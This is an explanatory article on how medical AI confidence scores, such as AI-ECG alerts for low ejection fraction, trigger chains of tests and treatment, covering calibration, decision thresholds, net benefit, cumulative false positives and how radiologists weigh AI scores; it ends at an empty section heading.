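# How AI Confidence Scores Set Off Chains of Tests and Treatment in Medicine

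## What confidence scores, care cascades and overdiagnosis are

Medical AI systems that read heart tracings (ECGs), scans or patient records usually produce a confidence score, a number showing how strongly the data point to a disease or to a patient getting worse. The score affects care when clinicians act on it, typically by ordering another test once it passes a fixed level, and the result of that test may lead to another. Doctors worried about such chains, known as care cascades, long before AI. They also worried about overdiagnosis, in which a test correctly finds a disease that would never have harmed the patient. AI adds a new way to start both, and it can run on every ECG or scan a hospital already takes.

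### One patient, one ECG

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes feels well and goes to a routine visit. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a short tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and her doctor sees nothing unusual in it. A type of software called AI-ECG then analyses the same tracing for signs of a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. An ECG does not measure ejection fraction, so doctors measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

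The software's score for her is above the threshold, the level at which the system raises an alert. The alert is a message in her record, and it makes her a "flagged" patient. Her doctor orders an echocardiogram and, after getting the report, refers her to a cardiologist. Each step up in care is called an escalation.

In July 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one such product, ECG-Low EF, for patients aged 40 or older at risk of heart failure (FDA, 2025). Its maker, Tempus, advises clinicians to "consider further diagnostic evaluation" after a positive result and not to start treatment on the result alone. EAGLE, a randomized trial of another AI-ECG, put more pressure on doctors. They received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, then further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not ordering it, according to *Provider Perspectives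 on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

### From tracing to number to alert

The software is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Developers train it on old ECGs from patients whose ejection fraction they already know. The program turns each tracing into a single number through a long series of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the number rises for patients with a low ejection fraction and falls for the rest. A last step usually scales the number to between 0 and 1. Tempus trained its model on more than 930,000 ECGs, then locked it so that every new tracing goes through the same calculations.

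A model's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, may not match the actual probability that a patient has the condition. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two common reasons. A model too complex for its training data fits random noise, so its risk estimates are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A model developed in a hospital where the disease is common may also overestimate risk in a clinic where it is rare. Among patients who score 0.7, then, 70% might have the condition, or 30%, and the only way to find out is to compare the scores with real outcomes.

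People use "confidence" loosely for several kinds of output that deserve separate names:

- A raw output only puts patients in order. The FDA's summary describes the number inside the Tempus software as an "uncalibrated risk score", which is a raw output in this sense.
- A probability makes a claim that anyone can check: of 100 patients at 20%, about 20 have the condition.
- A risk category is a band of probabilities with an action attached. Radiologists sort breast findings this way with a scale called BI-RADS. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, explain, category 3 means a chance of cancer of at most 2% and usually leads to an early repeat scan, while category 4A covers chances above 2% and up to 10% and often leads to a biopsy.
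- A yes/no result keeps only the side of the threshold on which the score fell. A patient barely over the line and a patient far beyond it get the same message.

Official documents also blur the distinction between a likelihood and a binary result. The FDA (2025) summary for a competing AI-ECG, from Anumana, describes its output as "a binary result of the likelihood of low ejection fraction", but clinicians receive only "detected", "not detected" or "error".

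### Ranking patients and getting the number right

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the condition above patients who do not. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A score can have either one without the other. Suppose, for example, that ten patients have an ECG, three programs score them, and echocardiograms later show that two of the ten have a low ejection fraction.

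| Patients | Low ejection fraction? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | No | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | No | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Score A ranks the patients perfectly, because both patients who have the condition score higher than all eight who do not. The C-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has the condition and one who does not, in which the patient with the condition has the higher score. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes it as running from 0.5 for a model no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one, and Score A reaches 1. For yes/no outcomes, the C-statistic equals another common measure, the AUC. But Score A's numbers are badly wrong as probabilities, because it gives eight patients a 60% risk and none of them has the condition.

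Score B gives everyone 20%, and two in ten do have a low ejection fraction, so its calibration is faultless. It is also no help in deciding whom to scan. Score C does reasonably well at both. Of the five patients at 40%, two have the condition, and of the five at 0%, none does. Its C-statistic is 0.81 if ties count as half. (Ten patients are far too few for a real check of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without.)

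Score A is more useful than it looks, since a threshold of 75% would flag exactly the right two people. A yes/no product can therefore work with an uncalibrated score, provided its makers chose the threshold by checking it against real patients. But treating the score as a probability can lead to unnecessary tests. For example, a rule of "scan everyone above 50%" would send all ten people for an echocardiogram.

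Van Calster and colleagues give a real case of this kind. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of 2 million UK patients, NICE Framingham ranked people very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

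Calibration also has stricter and looser definitions. The loosest compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of disease. The strictest requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. The ordinary definition, which lies between these, is that a predicted risk is right on average for the patients who receive it. Our patient's own chance of disease may differ from that average for reasons the model has no data on.

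### What a flag is worth

Once a threshold has turned the score into a yes or a no, other measures describe how well the system works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. A flagged patient will probably ask how likely she is to have the condition. The positive predictive value, rather than sensitivity or specificity, gives that probability. It is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the tested population that has the condition.

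In a test on 14,924 patients, the Tempus software had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%, but its positive predictive value was only 38%. More than six in ten flagged patients did not have a low ejection fraction. These figures imply that about 11% of all the patients had the condition. Patients without it outnumbered those with it by about eight to one, so wrongly flagging 17% of them was enough to produce most of the flags. Of the patients the software did not flag, 98% were free of the condition, compared with about 89% of all the patients tested.

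For the woman in the example, 38% is probably too high. The test included only people who had an echocardiogram within 30 days of their ECG, and most of them presumably had one because a doctor already saw a reason to order it. EAGLE took place in ordinary primary care, where about 22% of the flagged patients who went on to have an echocardiogram had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. The comparison is rough, because the software was different and only about half of the flagged patients in the alert group had the scan. Still, one would expect a lower figure in primary care, because testing people without symptoms predictably yields false positives, as *Context-aware monitoring* (Shaywitz, Price and Sodickson, 2026) points out.

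### The care cascade

Discussions of cascades in medicine usually go back to *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (Mold and Stein, 1986), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By the early 2000s, writers on medical technology were using the term for a chain of events that starts with an unneeded test, a surprising result or worry, and is then very hard to stop. One common trigger, directly relevant to AI alerts, is that doctors often fail to appreciate how likely a positive result is to be false.

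Care cascades can happen without AI. Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, describes Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old at an annual check-up. His doctor hears a heart murmur, probably a harmless one, and orders an echocardiogram. The scan suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Rodrigo sees a cardiologist and is then admitted to hospital, where doctors thread a catheter into the right side of his heart and find that the pressures are normal. Such chains are hard to break, according to Ganguli, because each step looks like a reasonable response to the one before. Perhaps the only unwise decision in this case was the first one.

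A care cascade is a chain of tests, visits and treatments in which each step prompts the next. Many definitions count only wasteful or harmful chains, but a neutral definition is better for judging AI because the value of the chains it sets off is in dispute. Some cascades find a cancer in time to treat it. In a national survey of US internists, most had seen cascades that uncovered something important as well as cascades that found nothing important.

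### Four ways the story can end

Suppose the cardiologist repeats the echocardiogram and finds an ejection fraction of 60%, which is normal. The alert was a false positive, meaning it flagged a patient who does not have the condition. Whether an alert counts as a false positive depends on the cutoff used to define the condition. An alert for a patient with an ejection fraction of 45% would be a false positive for the Tempus software, which is designed to detect 40% or less, but a true positive in EAGLE, which used 50% or less, as *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes.

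The ejection fraction may instead be normal, but the scan happens to show a widened aorta, and the cardiologist orders a CT scan to measure it. The widened aorta is an incidental finding, which Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, defined as one of the "actionable results that are unrelated to why one ordered the tests". The alert was still a false positive because the ejection fraction is normal, even though the aorta really is wide. Following up the aorta may save her life or may only lead to a series of scans.

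Now suppose the ejection fraction is 35%, so the alert was right. Without treatment, she would have become breathless within a few years and ended up in hospital. Treatment can slow that decline, so the early diagnosis is useful.

In the last version the ejection fraction is also 35%, but she would have lived to 90 and died of something else without ever having a symptom from her heart. This is overdiagnosis, a correct diagnosis that does not benefit the patient. Kale and Korenstein (2018), in *Overdiagnosis in primary care*, stress that it differs from misdiagnosis, though doctors and researchers often confuse the two. They mention a study of "overdiagnosed" heart failure in which about one patient in six probably did not have heart failure at all, and so had been misdiagnosed.

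The term "overdetection" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "over-detection" for false positives, meaning findings that prove benign, whereas *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* uses "overdetection" to define overdiagnosis.

The scan, the diagnosis and the tablets are the same in the last two versions of the story, and no doctor can tell at the time which one the patient is in. Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis across groups, for instance by following tested and untested people for years and counting the extra diagnoses. The usual measures of accuracy count an overdiagnosed patient as a true positive, so she raises the software's sensitivity and positive predictive value even though the alert did her no good and may have harmed her.

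Better calibration would not solve that problem. If the software had shown her doctor a well-calibrated 20% instead of only the word "detected", the doctor would have known more about the chance that she had a low ejection fraction, but no more about whether finding it would help her. For any such score, we should therefore ask what people do because of it and whether an accurate probability is enough for them to do the right thing.

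## How a score becomes an alert

The 67-year-old woman's ECG set off an alert because her score passed a threshold that someone had chosen. A lower threshold would catch more people with a low ejection fraction but also send more healthy people for an echocardiogram. Deciding how many needless scans to accept for each early diagnosis is partly a value judgment, and doctors had a formula for this tradeoff decades before AI.

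### The probability at which to act

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm on average, assuming that no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's derivation. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, and is either treated or not, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a value. Treatment leaves a patient with the disease better off by B, the benefit of needed action, and a patient without the disease worse off by H, the harm of needless action.

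If p is the probability of disease, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, and so the rule is to act when

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the benefit (B) to the harm (H). It is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

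*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives values of B and H for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which it estimates at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5% for surgery on a benign tumour. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. The threshold is low because, on these estimates, a missed cancer is far worse than needless surgery. In a health system with long waiting lists, H would be higher, because each needless operation also delays someone who needs one.

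H should cover everything that follows from a needless echocardiogram, including the cardiology visits and any incidental findings. The scan itself does the patient almost no direct harm, so anyone who counts only the scan will set the alert threshold too low. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for costs and benefits are rare.

Many hospital AI systems forecast an event, such as death within 90 days, rather than detect a disease the patient already has. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the 1975 formula goes wrong when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, because the event then counts twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Their replacement divides the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the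 same arithmetic in a drug example. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a stroke or serious bleed in 1% of the people who take it, and that either harm is as bad as a heart attack. The drug breaks even at a heart attack risk of 1% ÷ 10%, which is 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would drop to 5%. Setting a sensible threshold for a forecast therefore requires knowing how well the treatment works, which a study of the forecast's accuracy does not show.

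Doctors often act at probabilities quite different from the calculated thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on tuberculosis and found calculated treatment thresholds of around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, the average intuitive threshold was 52.5%. When the researchers put the professionals' own estimates of the harms into the formula, the threshold was 2.8%, and allowing for cost and regret raised it only to 11.9%. One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about a death they cause than about one they fail to prevent. It is debatable whether that is a mistake or a legitimate value, but an alert set at the calculated threshold would reach many doctors who see no reason to act.

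### Separate thresholds for testing and treating

An AI alert usually leads to a test before any treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers this case by replacing the single threshold with two. Testing makes sense only when the probability of disease falls between them. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive test should not lead to treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that even a negative test should not prevent treatment.

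The formulas, as de Rooij and colleagues give them, leave out any harm from the test itself:

testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the testing threshold is about 1.2% and the test-treatment threshold is 50%. A positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 1.2% to 10%, the point at which treatment breaks even, and a negative result lowers it from 50% to the same 10%.

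The gap between the two thresholds can be very wide. For unstable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, South African estimates put the treatment threshold at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis, with testing worthwhile from 0.08% and treatment without a test from 23%. For stable inpatients, the treatment threshold was 79.6%, with testing worthwhile from 8.2% and treatment without a test from 97%. The range in which a test is worth doing shrinks from both ends if the test is invasive or scarce.

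An alert that recommends an echocardiogram should use a cutoff close to the testing threshold, which can be far below the probability that would justify heart failure drugs. Problems arise when someone takes such an alert as a reason to treat.

### Net benefit

The threshold formula applies to one patient. To judge a whole alert system, researchers often use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

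net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

The first term is the share of all patients who are true positives, and the second is the share who are false positives, multiplied by a weight w. This weight is the threshold expressed as odds, which is again the ratio of H to B. At a 10% threshold the odds are 10 to 90, so w is 1/9. One true positive then offsets nine false positives, because a doctor willing to act at 10% accepts nine needless actions for each needed one.

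Vickers and colleagues use the example of prostate biopsy in men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. In their hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, which benefits from early treatment, and a second test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows the results for 1,000 men, with net benefit measured in true positives per 1,000.

| Policy | High-grade cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit, 10% threshold | Net benefit, 5% threshold |
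|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy men with a positive second test | 40 | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 53 |

At a 10% threshold, using the second test is the best policy, even though it misses 60 of the 100 cancers. At 5%, where finding one cancer is worth 19 needless biopsies, skipping the test and biopsying everyone is better. The test is equally accurate in both columns, but doctors and patients who choose the 5% threshold put less weight on avoiding a biopsy.

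Low-grade cancers add nothing to net benefit in this example because Vickers and colleagues treat finding them as overdiagnosis. Net benefit can therefore partly account for overdiagnosis if researchers can tell which diagnoses are worth having. Pathologists can do this for prostate tumours by grading them, but there is no such grading for a low ejection fraction.

### Thresholds chosen by a statistical rule

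In many studies, researchers choose the threshold that scores best on some statistic, without considering harms. A popular one is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Researchers calculate it at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the highest value. The index doesn't account for the base rate or what happens to patients afterwards.

Youden wrote in 1950 that his index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proved that this holds only when half the people tested have the disease. The index trades a point of sensitivity for a point of specificity, but when a disease is rare, a point of specificity covers far more patients. At a base rate of 25%, the index counts one missed case as equal to three false positives. At 75%, it counts one false positive as equal to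 three missed cases. By the same formula, at a base rate of 2% it would accept up to 49 false positives to catch one more case. That might be reasonable if the follow-up is a blood test, but surely not if it is a heart catheter. Smits objects only to using the index by default, since screening for a rare disease often does call for high sensitivity.

The ADNEX results show how much the choice can matter. The next table applies the sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues report to 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, as in their data. The last column counts each missed cancer as equal in harm to 16 needless operations, in line with their estimates.

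| Threshold | Missed cancers | Needless operations | Total harm, in needless operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from harms and benefits) | 8 | 230 | 361 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 | 577 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 876 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 1,633 |

Youden's index is the same at the 20% and 31% thresholds, and lower at the other two. The 31% threshold produces the fewest mistakes, 138 compared with 238 at the 6% threshold, but its mistakes do more than twice as much harm. A threshold chosen on statistics alone is also unstable in small datasets, because another sample from the same population could give a different "best" threshold.

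Both approaches are in current use. *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification* describes a model that predicts death after hip fracture surgery. A 50% threshold identified only 12.8% of the patients who died within a year. Using Youden's index lowered the threshold to 34%, which raised sensitivity to 51.7% and reduced specificity from 95.1% to 75.0%. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* instead bases its thresholds on possible actions, such as closer observation or drugs that help stop bleeding. These thresholds run from 5% to 20%, above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% and below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. The second method involves more judgement, but readers can see that judgement and disagree with it.

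### The same software in two clinics

Suppose an AI-ECG has a sensitivity and a specificity of 86% wherever it runs. In a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 patients have a low ejection fraction, the software flags 17 of those 20. It also flags 14% of the other 980, or 137 people. The positive predictive value is 17 out of 154, or about 11%.

In a cardiology clinic where the base rate is 20%, the software flags 172 of the 200 patients with the condition and 112 of the 800 without it, so the positive predictive value is 61%. The cardiology clinic does fewer than two echocardiograms for each case it finds, compared with about nine at the other clinic.

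If finding one case is worth nine needless scans, the net benefit is about 160 true positives per 1,000 patients in the cardiology clinic and about 2 in the first clinic, where false positives cancel out nearly all the benefit. A hospital that buys such a product and switches it on for every routine ECG is moving from a setting like the cardiology clinic towards one like the first clinic. Sensitivity and specificity also shift between populations, so testing the product locally is safer than relying on this arithmetic.

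### Ten algorithms on one recording

A hospital can run several algorithms on the same ECG, such as one for low ejection fraction and another for a narrowed aortic valve. Suppose it runs ten, each with a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. Each algorithm would flag only 5% of healthy patients, but only about 60% of healthy patients (0.95¹⁰) would get no flag from any of the ten. The other 40% would get at least one false alert.

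*Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs* (Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues, 2025) modelled blood tests for ten cancers, each with a false positive rate of 11%. Women took all ten tests and men took the seven that applied to them. About 62% of cancer-free people would have at least one false positive in a year. Among 100,000 adults, the tests would find 412 extra cancers and lead to 93,289 investigations of people without cancer. A single test for all ten cancers, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would find 298 extra cancers and lead to 497 such investigations. GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer test, funded the study, and the 11% is an assumption taken from mammography, but false positives add up across separate tests regardless of who funded the study.

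The 40% figure assumes that the ten algorithms make their mistakes independently, which may not hold. If they all made their mistakes on the same patients, only 5% of healthy people would get a false alert, and each of them would get ten. If the mistakes never overlapped, 50% would get one. Correlation changes how many people get false alerts, but the total stays the same, at an average of one for every two healthy patients.

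Different AI-ECG models probably share many of their errors. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* covers five models for different heart conditions, run on ECGs from 233,689 people. Each model's scores were linked to its target disease, but they were linked about as strongly, or more strongly, to many other heart and vascular diseases. The patterns of association were very similar across models, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.99. In *Identification and risk stratification of coronary disease by artificial intelligence-enabled ECG*, patients whom a model wrongly flagged for calcium in the coronary arteries were about seven times as likely to have heart failure as patients it correctly did not flag, and eleven times as likely to have a narrowed aortic valve.

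So the true figure for ten AI-ECGs is likely to be below 40%, with the false alerts concentrated in fewer people. Many of those people have some other heart disease, so a doctor who follows up a "false" alert may find something real. That could help the patient or start an unintended cascade of tests and treatment.

Repeated scoring also raises the chance of a false alert. If a hospital recalculated a deterioration score every hour with 95% specificity, and each hour's errors were independent, about 71% of stable patients would have at least one false alert within a day. Scores an hour apart draw on much of the same data, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 5%. False positives also accumulate when tests are further apart. In the mammography programme studied in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 4.1% of women had a false positive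 at their first screen, and an estimated 18.2% would have at least one over ten screens. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, a modelling study, estimates that about 40% of people would have at least one false positive if they took a bowel cancer test with 95% specificity every two years from age 50 to 74.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for the signal to persist. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* describes a wearable heart monitor with a false positive rate of 4.7% per heartbeat, or about 4,700 false alarms over the roughly 100,000 heartbeats in a day. Requiring five abnormal beats in a row would cut them by an estimated 90%, to fewer than 500. Independent errors would almost never occur five times in a row, so the several hundred remaining false alarms imply that errors cluster, probably because something like movement disturbs the signal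 for a while. Waiting also delays true alarms, which matters little over five heartbeats but more if a ward waits for several hourly scores.

### What reaches the clinician

The clinician may see the score as a number, a risk band or a yes/no result. A number keeps the most information. Wynants and colleagues point out that a patient at 30% may want different care from one at 2%, even if both fall below the threshold, and that a calibrated number lets patients apply their own thresholds. But a number doesn't help someone who doesn't know what level calls for action.

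Risk bands are quicker to use, which matters in an emergency department, but their labels can mislead. In *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 11,508 visits to a Taiwanese hospital in which patients had two ECGs and then went home. The AI ranked each ECG against a hospital-wide reference group and called the top 5% "high risk". Of the patients in that band at their first ECG, 3.9% died within 90 days, compared with 0.3% in the low-risk band. The ranking was informative, but 96% of the "high-risk" patients survived those 90 days. Bands defined by rank also don't show absolute risk, since 5% of the reference group would be "high risk" even if everyone in it were healthy. A patient's band can also change within hours. The number of patients in the medium and high bands combined fell from 3,308 at the first ECG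 to 2,571 at the second.

Reducing a score to yes or no discards the most information and applies the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity to every patient. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that formulas that assume fixed sensitivity and specificity, including those behind the 1980 thresholds, recommend too little testing. The best cutoff for a graded test depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A very high score might justify treating a patient who seemed unlikely to be ill, even when a plain "positive" would not.

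Some products combine a score with a yes-or-no result. hChestXR, a commercial system that reads chest X-rays, gives each of eight findings a confidence score from 1 to 100 and marks a finding as positive above 50, a threshold the manufacturer fixed. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) evaluated the system at a Turkish hospital without access to scores of 50 or below. The study therefore could not distinguish a 49 from a 2, assess the scores' calibration, or test any other threshold.

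### When the AI and the doctor disagree

Damar and Yaman studied 920 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. An emergency physician read the X-rays without seeing the AI's results or any clinical information, and the CT reports were treated as correct. There were 7,360 judgements across the eight findings, and the CT showed the finding in 1,232 of them. They then simulated two rules for combining the AI's and the physician's readings. One counts a finding as positive if either reading is positive, and the other requires both.

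| Rule | Findings detected | Findings missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 764 | 468 | 462 |
| AI alone | 899 | 333 | 181 |
| Either | 1,109 | 123 | 615 |
| Both | 554 | 678 | 28 |

The "either" rule detects 90% of the findings, and 64% of what it flags is real. The "both" rule detects only 45%, but 95% of what it flags is real. Moving from the AI alone to "either" adds 210 true findings and 434 false ones, or about two false positives for each extra finding. By the threshold formula, that is worthwhile for anyone willing to act when the probability of a finding is below about one in three. Moving from the AI alone to "both" loses 345 true findings to avoid 153 false positives, which makes sense only if a false positive is more than twice as bad as a miss. That is plainly not the case for a collapsed lung, but it might be if the next step were a risky procedure.

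The "either" rule does so well because the two readers often missed different findings. Both missed about 10% of the findings, almost exactly the share expected if their misses were independent. The share missed by both varied widely by type of finding, from 22 of the 98 lung nodules and masses to only 1 of the 65 collapsed lungs. The patients were also unusual, because a doctor had ordered a CT scan for every one of them and three-quarters had at least one of the findings. Among ordinary X-ray patients, the "either" rule would produce more false positives for each true one.

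Damar and Yaman tested only one physician, who never saw the AI's results. This is partly why the physician's misses could be independent of the AI's. In an ordinary emergency department, the AI's marks appear on the screen within about four minutes, and a doctor who sees them may start to make the same mistakes as the AI.

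## How clinicians respond to an alert

A clinician who sees an alert usually already has an opinion about the patient, and must combine the alert with that opinion to make a decision. Probability theory gives a correct way to combine them, and researchers have judged clinicians' decisions against it.

### Combining a score with what the doctor knows

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4). To update the odds, the doctor multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more common that evidence is in patients with the condition than in patients without it.

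Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a doctor and an AI each read all the chest X-rays. Each calls the X-ray positive for 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The doctor's positive readings include 80 patients with pneumonia and 180 without it, so a patient the doctor calls positive has a 31% chance of pneumonia. A positive AI result has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 20%, or 4, so if the AI's mistakes are independent of the doctor's, a positive result from the AI as well raises that chance to 64%.

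But the doctor and the AI are reading the same image, and both may mistake an old scar for pneumonia. Suppose the AI also flags 72 of the 80 patients with pneumonia and 120 of the 180 without it. The probability of pneumonia after two positives is then 72 out of 192, or 37.5%. The AI's agreement adds little because it mostly repeats the doctor's reading. A doctor who treats it as an independent opinion will count the same evidence twice and put the probability at 64%.

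Information that the AI did not have, such as the patient's symptoms, overlaps less with its score than information it already used, so it deserves more weight. This is the main reason to keep a doctor involved when the software reads images better than the doctor does.

If a doctor applied Bayes' rule with the right figures, seeing a score would never make their judgements worse on average, because a worthless score would not change their estimate. So if clinicians' judgements get worse when they see a particular kind of score, they are combining it wrongly with their other information.

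### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 radiologists with this standard. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford under four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on 224,316 X-rays, which uses only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

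The researchers ran the experiment in three versions, because radiologists differ in skill and may remember cases they have already seen. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same case twice. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

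Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai for the probability of each finding, and counted a finding as present if their average was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with experts, who can be wrong. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

The AI, with an AUC of 0.85, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

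The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also gained from it when they had been unsure themselves, and lost when they had been confident that nothing was there. Bayes' rule rules out such losses, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists were really combining the evidence:

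log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's score far too little weight and their own reading nearly its full weight. An AI score that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's score as independent of their own reading, which is the double counting in the pneumonia example.

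Neglecting the AI's score only loses useful information, but double counting it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have a finding, and for one patient the radiologist puts the chance at 60% and the AI puts it at 30%. Both have studied the same image, so the best estimate probably lies between 30% and 60%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's score as fresh evidence will raise the estimate to 85%, because 30% is three times the base rate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist underweights the AI and so goes up only to 67%, which is a smaller error but still a move in the wrong direction.

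The next table groups the readings by how double counting would affect them. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 overall.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
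| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero.

When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although by Bayes' rule it should have lowered them. From the radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss, which by the threshold formula means acting when the probability is above about one in three. An uncertain score therefore tends to raise estimates in the range where a small increase can change the recommendation from no follow-up to follow-up.

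The radiologists read old cases with no patient waiting, although paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer program might be more accurate, but it would still read the same image as the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should divide the X-rays, with the AI alone deciding those where its confidence is high and radiologists reading most of the others without seeing its score. A hospital that did this would be hiding a score from its own doctors, which might be hard to defend after a missed diagnosis.

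### When doctors follow wrong advice

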